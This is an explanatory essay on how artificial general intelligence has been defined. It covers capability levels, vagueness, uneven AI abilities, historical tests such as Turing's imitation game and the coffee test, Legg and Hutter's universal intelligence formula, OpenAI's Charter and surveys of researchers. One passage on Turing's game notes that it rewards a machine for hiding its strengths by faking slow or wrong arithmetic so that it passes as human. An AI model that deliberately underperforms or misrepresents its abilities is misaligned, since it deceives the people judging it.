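# Defining AGI as a direction of progress rather than a single milestone

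## What a definition of AGI has to settle

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means artificial intelligence that can do a very wide range of intellectual tasks at about human level or better. OpenAI uses the term in its mission statement, and most of its rivals pursue the same goal under that name or a similar one. People long spoke of AGI as a milestone that a machine would either have reached or not, with the first AGI built on a particular date. Many researchers and companies now describe it as a direction in which systems advance by degrees. Some also include the spread of AI through work and institutions in the definition. The disagreement is partly about machines and partly about what the term means, and a few distinctions help separate the two.

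### How broad and how good

A narrow AI system does one task or a few related tasks. Stockfish, a chess program, plays better than any human and does nothing else. A general system handles many unrelated tasks. In its first year, ChatGPT could write a passable short essay and simple code, among many other things, although its mathematics was poor and it often got facts wrong.

Breadth and level of skill are separate measurements. *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023) defines a system's performance as how well it does a task compared with people, and its generality as the range of tasks on which it reaches a given level. The paper gives the chess program Stockfish the highest performance rating but classes it as narrow. It classes the ChatGPT of 2023 as general but gives it the second-lowest performance rating, about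 as good as an unskilled person or somewhat better. Similarly, a pocket calculator is superhuman at arithmetic and useless at everything else, whereas the first large language models (programs that learn to predict the next word of a text) were general but weak, "barely articulate" in the words of Musser, in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*. Musser also reports a complaint from Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, that many people now use "AGI" to mean superhuman intelligence, which confuses generality with performance.

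Breadth comes in degrees. Morris and colleagues sorted systems only into narrow and general. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) reports that Kasirzadeh and Gabriel objected to this in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) and proposed five levels of generality, which rise with the number and variety of tasks a system has mastered. An exact definition of AGI therefore needs two cut-offs, one for how many tasks a system must perform and one for how well it must perform them. Morris and colleagues declined to fix the share of tasks, but they expected it to be very high and probably below 100%, since individual people also have uneven abilities and still count as generally intelligent.

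### A line or a scale, a system or a world

Definitions of AGI divide on two questions. The first is whether AGI is a threshold or a scale. On a milestone definition, a system either is AGI or is not, and the arrival of AGI has a date. A common example from surveys of AI researchers is a machine that can do most human professions at least as well as a typical person. On a directional definition, systems are more or less advanced towards AGI, and no single date marks its arrival. Agüera y Arcas and the computer scientist Peter Norvig took this view of general intelligence in 2023, when they called for "a multidimensional scorecard, not a single yes/no proposition" (quoted in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, 2025). Hendrycks and colleagues supplied something like that scorecard in *A Definition of AGI* (2025). They test a system in ten areas of mental ability, including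 memory and reasoning, and combine the results into a percentage. GPT-4, OpenAI's main model of 2023, scored 27%, and GPT-5, from 2025, scored 57%.

A scale of progress can include a threshold for AGI. Hendrycks and colleagues set the full score on their scale at the abilities of a well-educated adult, and that score could be called AGI. People who define AGI as a milestone and people who define it as a direction of progress disagree about whether any point on the scale deserves special status.

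A scale needs a way to compare AI systems, usually a benchmark, which is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. Researchers disagree about how well benchmark scores measure general intelligence. The AI researcher François Chollet argued in 2019 that benchmarks measure skill, and that with enough training data a developer can make a system skilled without giving it any general ability to reason. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) revisits this argument. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) adds that existing tests leave out parts of human cognition and lack solid comparisons with people.

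The other question is whether AGI is a property of a system or a state of the world that the system helps to bring about. Morris and colleagues firmly treat it as a property of the system. In their view, it is enough to show that the system can do the required tasks, even if nobody uses it, because requiring real use would bring in legal and social obstacles unrelated to the machine. They contrast an AI that can substitute for human labour with one that has replaced a certain amount of it. In 2016 Holden Karnofsky, then at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, instead defined "transformative AI" by its effect on the world, as AI that brings about a change at least as large as the agricultural or industrial revolution. He left open the possibility that such an AI might lack many human abilities.

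Some well-known definitions are ambiguous between the two. OpenAI's charter describes AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", which readers can take as a claim about either ability or the labour market. Morris and colleagues point out that people must deploy a system to realise its economic value.

Together the two questions give four kinds of definition.

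| | AGI as a property of a system | AGI as a state of the world |
|---|---|---|
| A line | A machine can do most human professions at least as well as a typical person | AI has caused a change as large as the industrial revolution |
| A scale | A percentage score over ten areas of mental ability: 27% for GPT-4, 57% for GPT-5 | The share of a country's work that AI does, rising or falling from year to year |

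Researchers who build or test AI mostly focus on the kind of progress in the left-hand column, partly because it is easier to measure. *From AGI to ASI* (2026), for instance, treats progress as a rise in a system's expected performance over a very broad set of tasks. It describes the progress of society as very important but leaves aside how to measure it.

The columns are connected by diffusion, the spread of a technology through an economy and society, including the changes in work and organisation that make it useful. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the research organisation RAND, separate three stages. First, a capability exists, probably inside the company that developed it. Next, companies build it into widely used products. Last, it measurably affects productivity, jobs or national security. The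 gaps between stages can be long. In American manufacturing, productivity gains came two to four decades after the first adoption of electric power. Sarma and colleagues doubt that AI must be as slow, since software travels over a network and ChatGPT had 100 million users within two months of its launch. But trying a chatbot is the easy part of diffusion, so that figure is little evidence of how fast a hospital or a ministry will reorganise its work around one.

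An AI researcher who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on jobs until 2045 may both be right, as the RAND review observes, because they are predicting different things.

### What "tall" has in common with "AGI"

The term AGI can be meaningful even if nobody can say where AGI begins. Ordinary words such as "tall" also lack a sharp boundary. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Vagueness* gives the example of a man of 1.8 metres, who is neither clearly tall nor clearly not tall, and no amount of measuring will settle the matter. Philosophers call a word vague when it has borderline cases like this one. "Tall" still has clear cases, since a man of 2.1 metres is tall and a man of 1.5 metres is not. It also has a clear direction, since extra height never makes anyone less tall.

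A vague term also carries information. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science treats "tall" as meaning "taller than t", where the value of t stays open. Someone who hears that Safia is tall, without being told that she is taller than 173 centimetres, can't rule out any height but should now think greater heights more likely than before. Similarly, "This system is close to AGI" can make greater capabilities more likely without ruling out any particular level.

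A vague definition of AGI is a problem for anyone who wants to date its arrival. In the ancient paradox of the heap, ten thousand grains of sand make a heap, and removing one grain never turns a heap into something else, so a single grain must also be a heap. The same argument can be made about AGI. If a system that can do every intellectual task people do lost one small ability, it would be odd to say that it had stopped being AGI. But after enough of these losses, only a pocket calculator would be left, and by the same reasoning it would still be AGI. Grading systems by level reduces this problem but doesn't remove it, because the boundary of each level is also vague.

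"AGI" is harder to handle than "tall" for two reasons. First, height is a single quantity, whereas "intelligent" leaves open which qualities count and how to weigh them against each other. If a new model is better than the old one at mathematics but worse at following a long conversation, people can disagree about whether it is progress, so this is a problem for directional definitions as much as for milestones. Second, "AGI" is ambiguous, like "child", which can mean either a son or daughter of any age or a young person. A speaker can clear up that confusion by saying which meaning is intended. Similarly, if one person uses "AGI" to mean a capable system and another uses it to mean a transformed economy, they can stop arguing once each has said so. But if both mean a capable system and disagree about whether the latest model is capable enough, it may be a true borderline case, which more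 explanation will not resolve.

People defining AGI can still draw a line by decision, as a law does when it treats everyone under eighteen as a child. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests judging such a line by whether it is simple, fruitful and close to existing usage, since no fact makes one line the correct one. But somebody has to say where the line is. In September 2026, OpenAI's president and the head of the chip maker Nvidia both spoke of AGI as having arrived. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) noted that neither man had named a definition, a test or a threshold.

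### Uneven abilities and the missing date

People who do well on one kind of mental test usually do well on others, but AI abilities are far more uneven. This unevenness is commonly called jaggedness, which *On Jaggedness* (Coey, 2026) defines as a pattern of pronounced strengths and weaknesses relative to humans that depends on the task. The image comes from a 2023 field experiment with management consultants. AI help substantially improved their work on some realistic tasks and made it worse on others that looked similar, according to *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026).

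In *Taking Jaggedness Seriously*, a talk from October 2025, Toner notes that the best models of 2024 got about half the questions right on GPQA, a benchmark of doctoral-level questions that a web search will not answer. The same models struggled to say whether two lines in a picture crossed once or twice. Those models are long out of date, but AI capabilities are still uneven. The 2026 edition of Stanford's AI Index, cited in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026), reported that robots succeeded at 12% of real household tasks while scores on software tasks were rising sharply.

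The date on which the best AI system first matches a skilled person varies by decades from task to task. Machines reached that level in arithmetic with the calculator and in chess in the 1990s, but they have not yet reached it in plumbing. The definition of AGI matters because of this spread. If all the dates fell in the same year, every reasonable definition would give roughly that year. Using the earliest date puts AGI implausibly far in the past, while using the latest means waiting for the hardest task on the list. Requiring "most tasks" gives a date in between, which moves whenever somebody adds a task or changes the weights. Coey notices the same split in everyday opinion, where some people judge AI by its best performances and others by its worst, so they disagree about how capable it is.

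Averaging a system's scores hides the problem, since two systems with the same average can be good at quite different things. Another response is to shorten the list of required abilities. One old proposal for AGI, the "coffee test", required a machine to enter a stranger's home and make a pot of coffee. According to the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell in Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?* (2024), common definitions dropped physical work when machines kept failing at it. Morris and colleagues also count physical skill as added generality but do not require it. There are decent reasons for leaving out physical work, but doing so brings the date of AGI forward without any change in the machines. Toner rightly calls the difference between definitions with and without it huge.

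It is unclear whether jaggedness will last. Toner thinks it may. Developers can train a model very hard where a computer can check the answer, as in mathematics and programming, but much less easily in business strategy. Some jobs also depend on knowledge that nobody has written down. She describes a colleague who manages grants through several awkward university websites and has to know whom to call when the guidance is out of date. Other people expect the gaps to close, because once AI can do AI research it can work on its own weak points. Toner accepts that AI may eventually surpass people at most or all things. If the gaps do close, the remaining crossing dates will bunch together, and the idea of a single milestone will make more sense.

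### What depends on the wording

Forecasts of AGI depend heavily on the definition. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median forecast gave an even chance that machines would outperform humans at every task by 2047, and an even chance of "full automation of labor" by 2116. The two descriptions sound similar, and Sarma and colleagues cite the 69-year gap as a sign of how strongly phrasing affects the answers. The survey predates several generations of models, so the gap is more informative than either date.

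Musser credits the term AGI with steering trillions of dollars of investment. Contracts between Microsoft and OpenAI also once made certain rights depend on AGI, but Siegler (2026) notes in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* that this link was gone by September 2026.

Defining AGI requires the most care when safety plans depend on the definition. In war games in 2024, according to the RAND review, participants' policy recommendations varied dramatically with how they defined AGI and how much warning they expected. A system may be dangerous in some field, such as hacking or biology, long before it is general, so OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have tied their strictest precautions to particular dangerous abilities. Sarma and colleagues argue that safety measures should respond to what systems can do, since a dangerous capability can matter before it is widely used, while policy on jobs and education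 can wait for observable changes in the economy.

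## 1950 to 2015: tests for human-level machines and a first continuous measure

Early proposals for recognising a human-level machine were mostly pass-or-fail tests. With a test, people can avoid arguing over what intelligence is, but the designer still has to choose a task, and any task leaves out some aspects of intelligence.

### Turing's imitation game

The British mathematician Alan Turing thought the question "Can machines think?" too meaningless to discuss. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950) he replaced it with a game. An interrogator exchanges typed messages with a man and a woman in another room and tries to work out which is which. The man tries to mislead the interrogator and the woman tries to help. Turing then asked whether the interrogator would be wrong as often if a machine took the man's part. In most later versions, a judge tries to tell a machine from a person.

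A machine that passes Turing's test can hold a conversation on any subject the interrogator picks. Turing's sample questions ask for a sonnet, a sum and a chess move. He deliberately excluded physical appearance and abilities, because he thought it unfair to penalise a machine for its looks, or a man for losing a race against an aeroplane. The interrogator can't ask for a practical demonstration, so a machine could pass without being able to handle objects.

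Turing also considered the objection that a machine might think but fail the test because it thinks very differently from a person. A man pretending to be a machine would likewise do badly, because his slow and inaccurate arithmetic would give him away. Turing called the objection very strong, but said it need not trouble anyone if a machine could play the game well anyway. On his account, then, the test can provide evidence that a machine is intelligent, but not that it isn't.

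The game also rewards a machine for hiding its strengths. In Turing's sample exchange, the respondent pauses for about thirty seconds before answering an addition problem, and the answer is wrong by 100. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, object that faking typing errors and poor arithmetic goes against the purpose of the test. They also mention a human who failed a Turing test because, as one judge put it, "no human being would have that amount of knowledge about Shakespeare".

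The philosophers Ned Block and John Searle argued that passing Turing's test is not enough to show intelligence, since an unintelligent machine could in theory pass by looking up its replies in an enormous table. Legg and Hutter note that this objection applies to any test that considers only outward behaviour, which includes most intelligence tests. Cohen (2005), in *If Not Turing's Test, Then What?*, reports that other critics found the test too dependent on language and too far removed from the physical world.

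Turing predicted that in about fifty years an average interrogator would have at most a 70% chance of correctly telling the machine from the human after five minutes. Machines have since done much better. *Artificial general intelligence* (2026) describes a 2025 experiment by Jones and Bergen in which judges took OpenAI's GPT-4.5 for the human 73% of the time after five-minute text conversations. GPT-5, a later model, still fell far short of the full score on the scale of Hendrycks and colleagues, so a machine can evidently pass Turing's test and lack much of what people now mean by general intelligence.

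Turing also predicted a gradual change in language and opinion, which he did not tie to a test. He thought that by the end of the century, usage and educated opinion would have changed so much that people could speak of machines thinking without expecting to be contradicted.

### Chess, jobs and a cup of coffee

Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, predicted in 1965 that within twenty years machines would be capable of doing any work a man can do. By 1985, machines were nowhere near that goal. A machine that fulfilled the prediction would satisfy almost any definition of AGI, and it could do the physical work that Turing left out. But the prediction is hard to use as a test because it doesn't specify which jobs to check or how well the machine must do them. It also concerns only what machines can do, not whether employers would use them.

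Earlier, in 1958, Simon and his colleagues Allen Newell and Cliff Shaw wrote that whoever built a successful chess machine would seem to have "penetrated to the core of human intellectual endeavor". *What is AGI?* (2013), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies risks from AI, quotes this passage. It also quotes their caution that there might be a trick to chess, some simple device as unlike human thought as a wheel is unlike a leg. The caution proved justified in 1997, when IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion Garry Kasparov largely by searching through enormous numbers of moves. Deep Blue could do nothing but play chess.

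MIRI uses driving to make a similar point, that a task can seem to require general intelligence until somebody finds a way to do it without any. A researcher in the 1960s might well have taken a car that drove itself through traffic as a sign of AGI, but Google built one with the help of very precise maps of the roads it would use.

Nils Nilsson, another early leader of the field, used many tasks instead of one. In 2005 he proposed an "employment test", which AI programs would pass by being able to do the jobs that people ordinarily do for pay. Sample jobs in his lecture slides include receptionist, financial examiner, computer programmer and housekeeping cleaner. He first wrote of programs performing these jobs, but then decided that they only needed the ability to do so, whether or not anyone had actually automated the jobs. One of his reasons was that many current jobs will disappear anyway,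 as buggy-whip making did. Nilsson therefore treated human-level AI as a property of the system, although he described it in terms of the labour market.

Passing the employment test would be strong evidence of broad and useful ability, but weaker evidence of ability in activities that nobody pays for, such as bringing up one's own children. The test is also stricter than human level in one respect, since no single person could do all the jobs on a long list. MIRI admits this is a bit unfair but considers it tolerable, because many unusually skilled people could pass nearly all the vocational exams if they had a lifetime to train for each one, and an AGI should learn much faster. A more serious problem is that thousands of separate programs, one for each job, could together pass the test without any of them being general. Nilsson wanted researchers to build a single system that could learn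 any of the jobs, but the test does not require one.

According to Foresight Institute's *Robo habilis*, Nilsson also suggested using his test to measure progress by the fraction of jobs that machines can do. The passing threshold then matters less, because a machine that can do 40% of jobs is ahead of one that can do 20%, wherever the threshold is set. But the fraction depends on how the list of jobs divides up work. Splitting "programmer" into ten specialities would raise the score of a system that writes good code but cleans badly.

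The coffee test began in 2007, when Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak said he doubted that any robot would ever make coffee in a house it had never seen. In *Mapping the Landscape of Human-Level Artificial General Intelligence*, Adams, Arel and colleagues (2012) turned this remark into a full procedure. The robot knocks at the door of a stranger with no special knowledge of robotics, explains why it has come and waits to be invited in. It then has to find the kitchen and everything it needs to make coffee, prepare it to the householder's taste and serve it in another room. It may ask questions, but nobody may physically help it.

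A robot that passed would have to combine sight, speech, planning and careful handling of objects, and discover problems as well as solve them. Adams and colleagues think the test would be extremely hard to cheat, because programming the movements for every pot and kitchen in advance would be impractical. The history of chess and driving gives some reason to doubt this. The test also leaves out most intellectual work. Adams and colleagues expect a ten-year-old to pass after about a week of practice in various homes, so passing would not show that a robot could do skilled adult work such as auditing a company.

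In 2013 MIRI ranked four tests in what seemed to be increasing order of difficulty: the Turing test, the coffee test, earning a degree by attending university as an ordinary student, and Nilsson's employment test. Language models have upset that order by doing well in university exams while robots still fail at most household tasks, so the tests make a poor scale for measuring progress.

### A name for the goal

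Nilsson called his goal "human-level AI". The earliest known use of "artificial general intelligence" is in *Nanotechnology and International Security*, a 1997 paper on future arms races by Mark Gubrud of the University of Maryland. Gubrud meant systems that rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed, reason with general knowledge, and can be used wherever an industrial or military operation would otherwise need human intelligence. They did not have to be conscious or modelled on the brain. He wrote that computers had already replaced people in many particular lines of work, but that no general replacement for the human brain yet existed. With such a replacement, a state could run its mines, factories and battles without people who tire or resist orders.

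Gubrud thought AI would probably "evolve through varied and unexpected forms, bypassing human equivalence". If so, machines may pass the human level without ever being simply equal to a person.

The term spread by a different route. Around 2002 the AI researcher Ben Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book on AI with broad abilities at the human level and beyond. Goertzel writes in *Who coined the term "AGI"?* that their working title was "Real AI" and that he asked friends for something less controversial. He later told MIRI that the title was a problem because narrow AI is also real AI in its own sense. Shane Legg, who had worked for Goertzel and later became a senior researcher at Google DeepMind, suggested "Artificial General Intelligence". Goertzel learned of Gubrud's paper only some years afterwards.

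The term "AGI" mainly distinguished the goal from narrow AI such as Deep Blue. The inventor Ray Kurzweil already used "strong AI" for much the same idea, but Goertzel objected that this term implied existing programs were weak, which was rude to their makers and untrue of Deep Blue's chess. He also objected that philosophers used "strong AI" for a claim about whether machines have minds, a question his own term was not meant to settle. He had doubts about "general" too, because every real system is better at some problems than at others. He accepted that generality comes in degrees and later gave a formal definition of it that separates it from the degree of intelligence.

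### Universal intelligence

In 2007 Legg and Marcus Hutter proposed a measure of intelligence with no pass mark. Informally, they considered an agent more intelligent the better it reaches its goals across many different environments, and they turned this idea into a formula.

An agent is anything that chooses actions, and an environment is anything that responds to each action with an observation and a numerical reward. In one of Legg and Hutter's examples, the agent guesses how many heads will come up in a toss of two coins and wins a dollar if it is right. With fair coins, the best policy is always to guess one head. If the coins are biased, an intelligent agent will notice after a while and change its guess. Legg and Hutter write V for the total reward an agent can expect in a given environment, which they cap at 1.

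There are infinitely many environments, so Legg and Hutter could not weight them all equally. They gave more weight to simple ones. The complexity of an environment, K, is the length in bits of the shortest computer program that describes it. A string of a trillion zeros has a low K because a very short program can print it, whereas a long random string usually has no description much shorter than itself. Each additional bit halves the environment's weight, which is therefore 2^(−K). The universal intelligence of an agent π is the weighted sum of its expected rewards over all environments μ that a computer program can describe:

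Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

The weights express Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. Most people continue the series 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10. A more complicated formula fits the same four numbers and gives 58, but that answer would count as wrong on an intelligence test. Legg and Hutter wanted their measure to reward agents that, on average, make the simpler assumption.

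Suppose there are only two environments, a simple one with K = 1 and a more complex one with K = 3. Their weights are 1/2 and 1/8.

| | Weight | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected reward in the simple environment (K = 1) | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Expected reward in the complex environment (K = 3) | 0.125 | 0.2 | 1.0 |
| Weighted total | | 0.475 | 0.375 |
| Average with equal weights | | 0.55 | 0.75 |

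Agent A's total is 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.125 × 0.2 = 0.475, and agent B's is 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.125 × 1.0 = 0.375. By this measure A is more intelligent, because it does better in the environment that has more weight. With equal weights, B would be clearly ahead. If the complex environment's description were one bit shorter (K = 2 instead of 3), the two agents would tie at 0.5.

That bit can depend on the programming language. Translating a program from one language into another adds at most a fixed length, which hardly matters for a long description but can matter a lot for a short one. Legg and Hutter concede that changing the language can change which of two agents ranks higher. They expect the effect to be minor for highly intelligent machines and reasonable languages, but they have no elegant way to remove it. Some critics reject the weights altogether. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial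 Superintelligence* (2025) supports judging decisions across many environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor.

The scale has no mark for human level. An agent that acts at random is near the bottom, and AIXI, a theoretical agent that always takes the action with the highest expected reward, is at the top. Deep Blue scores very low because chess is one fairly complex environment among infinitely many. It ranks below a program that records which actions have earned rewards before, because that program can learn something in almost any environment. Legg and Hutter did not know where people would fall on the scale. They thought people might not score much higher than some learning algorithms, because much of the human brain specialises in handling information from human senses.

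Nobody can calculate the score exactly, because no program can find K for every environment. Legg and Hutter defend the definition by comparing it with randomness. If mathematicians defined a random sequence as one that passes a particular list of tests, somebody could construct a regular sequence that passed them all. They argue that it is better to define the ideal cleanly and accept that every test of it is imperfect. Chollet's objection to benchmarks rests on similar reasoning. But a definition that nobody can compute needs a practical substitute, and whoever builds one must again choose tasks and weights. Legg and Veness (2011) worked on a substitute in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* and acknowledged that building a practical test was not straightforward. The formula has mainly influenced later ideas, such as Chollet's measure of the ability to learn new skills,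 which Bennett (2025) describes as a descendant of it.

### The 2012 roadmap

Adams and colleagues thought that even a universally accepted formula for general intelligence would not define human-level intelligence. People are not general in the way that AIXI is, because human intelligence favours the kind of environment in which it develops, and nobody had found a way to describe that kind of environment formally. The group, which included Goertzel, held a workshop at the University of Tennessee in October 2009 to plan a route to human-level AGI, and published the result in 2012. The route started from the abilities of a newborn child and ended at Nilsson's goal of automating most paid work.

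Between these points they placed seven scenarios, each combining an environment with a set of tasks. In one, a system has to learn video games that its developers have never seen, using only the picture, the sound and the controls. In another, a robot or simulated character attends a preschool, where it plays with blocks and balls and talks to people. In others, a system works through a school reading course or joins a real high-school class as an on-screen character. The coffee test is also on the map.

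The group had several reasons for not settling on one test. A designer who starts from a single environment tends to choose tasks that suit it, and the group considered robot football, a popular competition at the time, much too narrow. AGI researchers also disagreed about where to begin. Those who worked on robots and neural networks often wanted to develop sight and movement before language, while those who worked on logic preferred to start with language and reasoning. The group proposed a map instead of a contest because a contest's organisers would have had to decide which abilities came first, and any fixed order would have favoured one camp.

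Adams and colleagues acknowledged that a long list of tasks has a weakness, because developers could write a separate narrow program for each task and add a switch that selects the right one. They hoped to discourage this by using broad families of tasks, many of which require learning, and by drawing the environment from a wide class, such as any preschool instead of one the developers knew in advance.

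They were also cautious about measuring partial progress. They thought a detailed measuring system for AGI was practically impossible because human abilities are so varied. They listed 14 areas of competence, including memory, planning and emotion, but could not tell from psychology whether the list was complete. They also cited the researchers John Laird and Robert Wray, who warned that a design that meets some requirements for general intelligence may not extend to the rest. A system that does half the tasks might therefore need a complete redesign to do the other half, and no one could tell this from its score.

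Adams and colleagues nevertheless offered rough guidance. If a system did well on tasks covering 25% of the areas in several scenarios, its makers could reasonably claim interesting progress. At 50% they could claim very substantial progress, and at 90% they could say they were almost there. The group was right to describe these as qualitative judgements, because counting areas gives emotion the same weight as reasoning. That is as much a choice as weighting environments by their simplicity, and a different choice could change which system ranks first.

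## 2016 to 2022: definitions by effect on work and society

From about 2016, many definitions of advanced AI weighted abilities based on the economy or history. Under these definitions, an ability matters because people pay for that kind of work or because it could change society.

Definitions by effect suited people who had to decide what to do about AI. Karnofsky wrote *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2016) while helping a large grant-maker decide where to spend its money. He wanted to know how many people a development would affect and how deeply, and he put aside debates that had no bearing on this, such as whether machines could be conscious.

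### The OpenAI Charter

In its Charter of April 2018, OpenAI uses the term AGI for "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Each part of this definition leaves something unspecified.

"Highly autonomous" does not specify how much autonomy a system needs or for how long. A system that writes a whole program from a short request is more autonomous than one that completes a line at a time, but a person may still have to choose the project and check the result. OpenAI has not always included this condition. In *The OpenAI Mission*, Brockman and Sutskever wrote "automated systems", which is weaker, since a welding robot in a car factory is automated but has very little autonomy. OpenAI's *Our vision for the future of AGI* uses the phrase "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans", with no mention of autonomy or work.

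"Outperform humans" could mean outperforming typical workers, the best specialists or whole teams. The phrase also leaves open whether cost counts. A system that drafted better contracts than any lawyer, at ten times the price, would outperform lawyers in quality, but few firms would use it.

"Most economically valuable work" could mean most kinds of job, most hours worked or most of what employers pay in wages. If it means wages, an hour of surgery counts for more than an hour of cleaning. All three readings leave out unpaid work, as Nilsson's employment test does, but they include physical work, which is a large part of paid work.

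A further difficulty is that the set of valuable work changes as machines take it over. Suppose that office work earns 60% of all wages and other work earns 40%. An AI that did all office work better than people would outperform them at most economically valuable work. Once companies adopted it, competition might cut the price of office work by 95%. If people kept buying the same amounts of everything, office work would fall to about 7% of the total value (3 units for every 40 units of other work). The AI would then no longer meet the definition, even though it was as capable as before. In practice people would buy more office work as it became cheaper, so the fall would be smaller. Something similar happened to farming, which occupied most people before the industrial revolution and now occupies a few per cent of workers in rich countries, largely because machines took over the work.

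One remedy is to fix the list of work at a particular date. *Forecasting Transformative AI* (Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee, 2019) reports a 2018 survey of people at three AI conferences, which asked about all the tasks "that humans are currently paid to do". The median respondent thought AI could already do 21.5% of them and would be able to do 40% in five years and 60% in ten. The median forecast gave an even chance that AI would be able to do 90% of them within 25 years, and an even chance of 99% within 50. Using the share of tasks turns economic value into a scale, with no need to decide what "most" means. But a fixed list goes out of date as jobs disappear and people take up new ones.

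The Charter definition also mixes what a system can do with the state of the economy around it, which critics in 2025 called a category error. OpenAI nevertheless used it as a milestone. It promised that if another safety-minded project came close to building AGI first, it would stop competing with that project and start helping it. A typical trigger would be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years", which nobody can judge without knowing what counts as success. The Charter also said that OpenAI expected AI to have a broad impact on society before AGI, so reaching the milestone would not mark the start of the effects.

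### Transformative AI

Karnofsky's "transformative AI" drops the comparison with human ability. He thought that his rough definition, a change at least as large as the agricultural or industrial revolution, left too much to judgement, so he added a more detailed one. An AI is transformative if it meets at least one of these conditions:

- It could do everything that human scientists do, unaided, in developing a technology that people eventually credit as the main driver of such a change.
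- It could do the tasks that in 2016 made up most full-time jobs in the world, or earned more than half of all wages, unaided and at roughly the cost of human labour.
- It is itself the main driver of such a change, for example as a surveillance system or an autonomous weapon.

The jobs condition resembles the Charter definition, but Karnofsky specified the date, the cost and two possible meanings of "most". This condition concerns only what AI could do, while the other two depend on what happens afterwards, so people may be able to confirm those only in hindsight. Karnofsky accepted that neither the rough nor the detailed definition strictly implies the other. For instance, if governments banned an AI that could do most of the jobs of 2016, it would meet the detailed definition without transforming anything.

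Karnofsky wanted the term "transformative AI" to include systems well short of AGI. An AI that read the scientific literature, proposed hypotheses and designed experiments might speed up technology as much as the industrial revolution did, even if it could do little else. He put the chance of transformative AI within 20 years at 10% or more. He was only moderately confident in that estimate, but highly confident that a thorough investigation would put the chance at 1% or more.

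Other people soon used "transformative" more loosely. Consultants and the White House, for example, described AI as transforming business and daily life, which is a much smaller claim. In *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence*, Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone (2019) tried to sort out these uses by studying how earlier technologies had changed society. They concluded that the important changes had all been "practically irreversible", meaning that no group could undo them even if it had the will, knowledge and resources. Giving up electricity now, for example, would probably kill a great many people, because healthcare and trade depend on it. Such changes also vary in breadth (how many parts of life they affect) and extremity (how large they are for their time). Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone used these criteria to define three levels.

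| Level | Kind of practically irreversible change | Historical analogue |
|---|---|---|
| Narrowly transformative AI | Mainly in one domain, such as warfare or education | The effect of nuclear weapons on warfare |
| Transformative AI | Broad enough to affect most important aspects of life, with a general rise in productivity as one sign | Electricity, the internal combustion engine |
| Radically transformative AI | Extreme enough to change measures of human progress and well-being radically | The agricultural and industrial revolutions |

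Karnofsky's "transformative AI" matches the bottom row of the table, even though the middle row has that name. Readers of a forecast of "transformative AI" therefore need to know whether the forecaster means a change like electricity or one like the industrial revolution.

The levels grade effects, and AI need not pass through them in order. Nuclear weapons changed warfare without leading to any broader transformation, at least directly. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone warn that radical change might also arrive without a smaller change first to signal it. They also point out that clusters of technologies brought about the industrial revolution, with no single technology clearly responsible. AI may be more like a cluster too, since it includes language, vision and robotics.

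All three levels depend on an AI's potential for change, because nobody can be sure in advance what a technology will do. Classifying AI by its potential lets governments prepare before the effects arrive, but it also makes every classification a forecast, so two people can agree on what a system can do and on everything that has happened so far, and still disagree about its level. Potential also depends on more than the technology itself. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone thought that AI surveillance might permanently strengthen authoritarian governments, but that politics would matter more than technology in whether it did.

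### Every task or every job

Surveys of AI researchers give some idea of how much difference it makes to ask about jobs. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reports a 2016 survey sent to 1,634 researchers who had published at two leading machine learning conferences, of whom 352 replied. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports a third round from late 2023, with 2,778 researchers who had published in six leading venues.

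The surveys had two questions about complete automation. One was about when "high-level machine intelligence" would exist, defined as the point when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". The other was about "full automation of labor", the point when machines could carry out every occupation better and more cheaply. In 2023 both definitions included instructions to leave out work where being human is an advantage, such as sitting on a jury, and to "Think feasibility, not adoption."

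Each respondent matched three probabilities with three dates. Grace and colleagues fitted a curve to each person's answers and averaged the curves. The table shows the year in which the average curve reaches 50%.

| Survey | Every task | Every occupation | Gap in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2138 | 77 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 |

If occupations consist of tasks, machines that can do every task can do every occupation. Full automation of labour should therefore come no later than high-level machine intelligence, but forecasts in every survey round put it more than sixty years later. The two questions seem to have been put to different people, so few respondents can have contradicted themselves. Grace and colleagues call the result surprising and do not know what explains it.

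Respondents may have been thinking about adoption. "Full automation" sounds like something employers have already done, and people could easily overlook an instruction to consider only feasibility. Even the RAND review by Sarma and colleagues describes the question as requiring economic deployment, although the question's wording rules that out. If this misreading explained the whole gap, it would mean researchers expected AI to spread more slowly than electric power did in American factories.

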